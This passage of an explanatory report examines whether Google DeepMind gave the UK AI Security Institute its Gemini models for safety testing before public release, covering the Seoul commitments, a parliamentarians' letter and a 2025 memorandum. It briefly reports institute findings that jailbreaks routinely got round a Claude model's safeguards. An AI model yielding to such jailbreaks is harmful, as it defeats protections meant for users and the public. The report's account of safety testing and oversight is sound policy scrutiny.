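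Forcing companies to submit their models for testing would also be difficult. Britain has minimal jurisdiction over the most powerful AI companies, as TIME noted, and even Google DeepMind has an American parent company. A British law could keep an untested model off the British market, but the company could still launch it elsewhere, as Google had done with its Gemini version of Bard. Criminals abroad could then use the model against people in Britain, who would be unable to use it themselves. A legal power would therefore work best if companies valued the British market enough to submit their models, or if other governments adopted similar rules.

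Labour had promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and in its January 2025 reply it said it would put AISI on a statutory footing. But according to Wiggin's quotation of the reply, this would strengthen AISI's role in "leading voluntary collaboration", which is weaker than a power to demand models. In July 2026 AISI still depended on voluntary cooperation, and the Ada Lovelace Institute was calling for a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

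### The other laboratories' later tests

Voluntary access widened after April 2024. Anthropic let AISI test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June, and OpenAI did the same with o1 later in the year. According to TIME, AISI used the same workaround for classified subjects as it had with Ultra.

AISI and its American counterpart also tested a version of Claude together. They found that it was better than any other model they had tested at software engineering tasks that might help speed up AI research, and that jailbreaks could "routinely" get round its safeguards. In practice, a company could work with both institutes, though Clegg had presented the American one as an alternative to dealing with Britain.

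That November, *Our First Year*, a review by AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with AISI to test their most advanced models. They did not mention Meta, but the word "among" means it may also have taken part. They hoped to work with more companies the following year.

Google DeepMind had been first, but Anthropic and OpenAI, which disclosed AISI's tests when they launched their models, were more open about them.

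## Gemini 2.5 Pro and later models

Google DeepMind gave AISI access to Gemini Ultra before launch, but AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after Google released it on 25 March 2025, a little over a year after Ultra. Google said the new model beat rival systems on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". The company did not disclose the timing of AISI's access until late August, although a magazine had asked in April about AISI's role.

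### The release and the missing safety report

Google first offered the model as Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, and within days opened it to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people. It published no safety results at the time. AI companies usually report these in a model card, which describes how they built and tested the model. In July 2023 Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on all major releases more powerful than the existing state of the art, and Fortune (2025) judged that this promise almost certainly covered 2.5 Pro.

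On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no model card because the release was "experimental". She said that Google had run safety tests and would publish a card at the production launch. Six days later Fortune asked Google whether AISI had taken part in the testing. According to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a spokesperson replied that Google had tested the model internally before release, but did not answer the question about AISI. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems.

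The card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It was short, at eight pages according to TIME or six according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025). PauseAI said the card did not mention outside testing. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". On 28 April it added a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations, which had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Google now mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them, either then or in the longer technical reports it published by the end of June.

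In August a Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that AISI and a group of outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, had tested the model. Google said that AISI received it only after 25 March. TIME did not report how long after, or when the other testers received it. Some critics concluded that nobody outside Google had early access, since AISI had none. That is plausible, but Google did not say so.

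Google's answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, give some details of its outside testing. According to the institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Google gave at least one outside tester between three and five weeks of continuous access before deployment. Testers could query the model with its safety filters switched off, and Google neither logged nor kept what they typed. These are decent terms, and the access period is longer than the two to three weeks OpenAI reported for GPT-5.

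But testers had this access to a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro called "Preview 05-06". The name suggests a date of 6 May, six weeks after the model was first released to the public. If Google counted this as testing before deployment, it must have meant before the finished product was deployed. Other testers may have had more limited access to an earlier version. The institute's comparison also lists AISI by name among the outside testers of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Google's testers are anonymous.

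### The lawmakers' letter

On 29 August PauseAI's British branch published an open letter to Hassabis from 60 parliamentarians, whom its volunteers had recruited by emailing their representatives. The signatories came from more than ten parties and included MPs, peers and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner on digital rights, both signed. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 signatories.

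The signatories accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They based this accusation on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and other companies made at the next summit, in Seoul. They did not mention the Bletchley testing statement. TIME and Nolan both date the Seoul summit to February 2024, but it took place in May, and the UK government first published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May. The government presented the commitments as building on the agreements made at Bletchley. Like the Bletchley statement, the commitments are voluntary, but it is much easier to hold a company to them because they are numbered undertakings by the companies themselves.

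In the first of these undertakings, companies promise to assess the risks of a frontier model "before deploying that model", and to consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate". In the eighth, they promise to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" are involved in assessing the risks. They also promise to report publicly on their models' capabilities and their risk assessments. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* explains that they need not publish information that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld details with trusted bodies such as governments.

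The case under the eighth commitment is strong. The words "if at all" let a company comply by saying that no government took part, but not by refusing to answer. Google left the question open for five months. The exemption for commercial secrets is a poor excuse, since Google named AISI in August without any obvious harm to itself. Google's best defence is that the commitment sets no deadline, so a late explanation still counts. But then a company could wait until it had replaced the model, when the explanation would be of little use to anyone deciding whether to trust the model.

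The case under the first commitment is weaker, and even PauseAI claims only that Google violated the spirit of that commitment. Google says it tested the model internally before release, and the phrase "as appropriate" gives companies a lot of freedom over outside evaluations. Withholding the model from AISI until after the launch therefore did not breach the wording. PauseAI also cites the delay in publishing the first report. The delay is some evidence that the testing was unfinished in March, though companies can take weeks to write up and approve results they already have.

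Google DeepMind told TIME that it was "fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments". It added that AISI and other outside testers had helped check its models for safety, including Gemini 2.5. This was true, but anyone who read it without the rest of TIME's article would probably have assumed that AISI's checks came before the release.

The signatories wanted Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to state for each release which governments and outside groups had tested the model and when. The last request resembles one the Commons committee made to the government in 2024.

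Other companies had also fallen short. xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, released in July, and OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took to publish its first card. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that his group had focused on Google because it was nearby.

### Whether an "experimental" release is a deployment

Much of Google's defence depends on the word "experimental". Doshi said such releases are meant to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it before the production launch. This is a reasonable way to develop software. A company still changing a model every few weeks would have to keep redoing its safety report, and results for an early version might mislead people about the final one. If Google had confined the model to a few thousand volunteers, few people would have called it a deployment.

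Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public. The signatories argued that when anyone on the internet can use a frontier system, "it has been deployed in every meaningful sense". Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared the practice to a car manufacturer asking the public for feedback on when the brakes fail.

The signatories are right about this, because an attacker can misuse a model as soon as it is public, whatever its label. PauseAI adds that the "preview" model for which Google published a card in April was essentially the same as the "experimental" one. If so, Google delayed the safety report without needing the time to finish a different model.

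### Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and published a detailed safety report the same month, without the delay seen with 2.5 Pro. The general account of outside testing in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) refers to "specialist independent groups" chosen for their expertise, and does not name AISI or anyone else. The groups used their own methods on a "similar earlier version" of the model. Google says the final version was not materially more capable, and that it ran limited extra tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to check this.

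Google used the outside results to help decide whether Gemini 3 Pro had reached any of the company's "critical capability levels", the points at which Google thinks a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. Google concluded that the model had not reached any of them and decided that it could release the model. The outside testing therefore took place before release, regardless of who did it.

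In chemistry and biology, the outside testers found that the model might save time for technically trained users but was of little use, and sometimes a hindrance, to people with less training. For radiological and nuclear risks, they rated its potential for misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades. In Google's own cybersecurity tests, it solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set and none of 13 in a newer one. These results triggered an early warning but did not reach the critical level.

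Google also says in the report that it runs these early-warning tests for the "first external deployment" of a new frontier model. If that includes experimental releases, Google is using a definition of deployment close to the signatories', at least for its own tests.

The government has not confirmed whether AISI was among the testers. In January 2026, an MP asking about access to other companies' models assumed that Google DeepMind had given AISI Gemini 3 before deployment. The minister declined to give a running commentary and neither confirmed nor corrected this, adding only that AISI aims to publish results where it can, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI had by then evaluated more than 30 models but had mainly shared the results within government and with the companies, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier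 AI Trends Report*.

### The December 2025 memorandum

On 11 December 2025, a few weeks after the launch of Gemini 3, the UK government published the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which covers public services, science and AI security. Hassabis signed it with Liz Kendall, the technology secretary. In the security section, the company promises to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to exchange more technical information with it, including on signs that AI progress is speeding up.

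This is the clearest published commitment on access that Google DeepMind has given AISI. The company's chief executive signed it, whereas the June 2023 pledge was announced by Sunak. It covers "frontier models" in general, so it should apply to future models until the memorandum expires, 36 months after the last signature.

The memorandum's promise to AISI does not specify timing, however. The June 2023 pledge was for "early or priority access", and only "priority" remains. Elsewhere in the memorandum, British scientists get "priority access" to tools such as AlphaGenome and WeatherNext, which suggests that the word means preference over other users, not necessarily access before release. The promise to AISI also appears in a sentence about joint research. Isaac and Larter described the agreement as broadening the partnership "from testing" to more fundamental research, so Google DeepMind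 may have considered early testing already settled and seen no need to write it down. In that case, AISI has no written commitment to cite if the company changes its mind.

The government also cannot enforce the memorandum, which is "voluntary, not legally binding". If Google gave AISI its next model a month after launch, it could still argue that it had fully complied.

### Gemini 4 and the law

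Google released a series of smaller models during 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists documents for many of them, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. The next major release was Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September, Google announced that it would withhold this model from the public for now (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The first users were a select group of trusted cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program, who received the model without its usual guardrails (Kovacs, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, 2026).

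Google followed this on 13 October with a post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google DeepMind's much longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent outside testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for cybersecurity and for harmful manipulation. Outside testing has become a regular part of Google's safety reports, but that alone does not establish that AISI was one of the testers, or that it had the model before the defenders did.

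A staged release like this one also makes "before release" harder to define. If AISI received Argon in early October, it would have had the model before the public but after the first outside customers. The public launch is the date that matters for most kinds of misuse, but AISI would have needed to start testing before 30 September to cover the risk that a vetted user misuses the model or leaks the help it gives.

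For comparison, Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but kept it from the public because of its hacking abilities. AISI was the only government body outside the United States given access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. AISI can therefore publish quickly about a named model when the developer is willing. The same article reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Gemini, but does not specify which version of Gemini AISI tested or whether that version was already on sale.

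As of December 2026, no UK law compels Google DeepMind or any other developer to give AISI a model before release. During the 2024 election campaign, Peter Kyle said he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. He became technology secretary after the election, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for AI regulation to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach.
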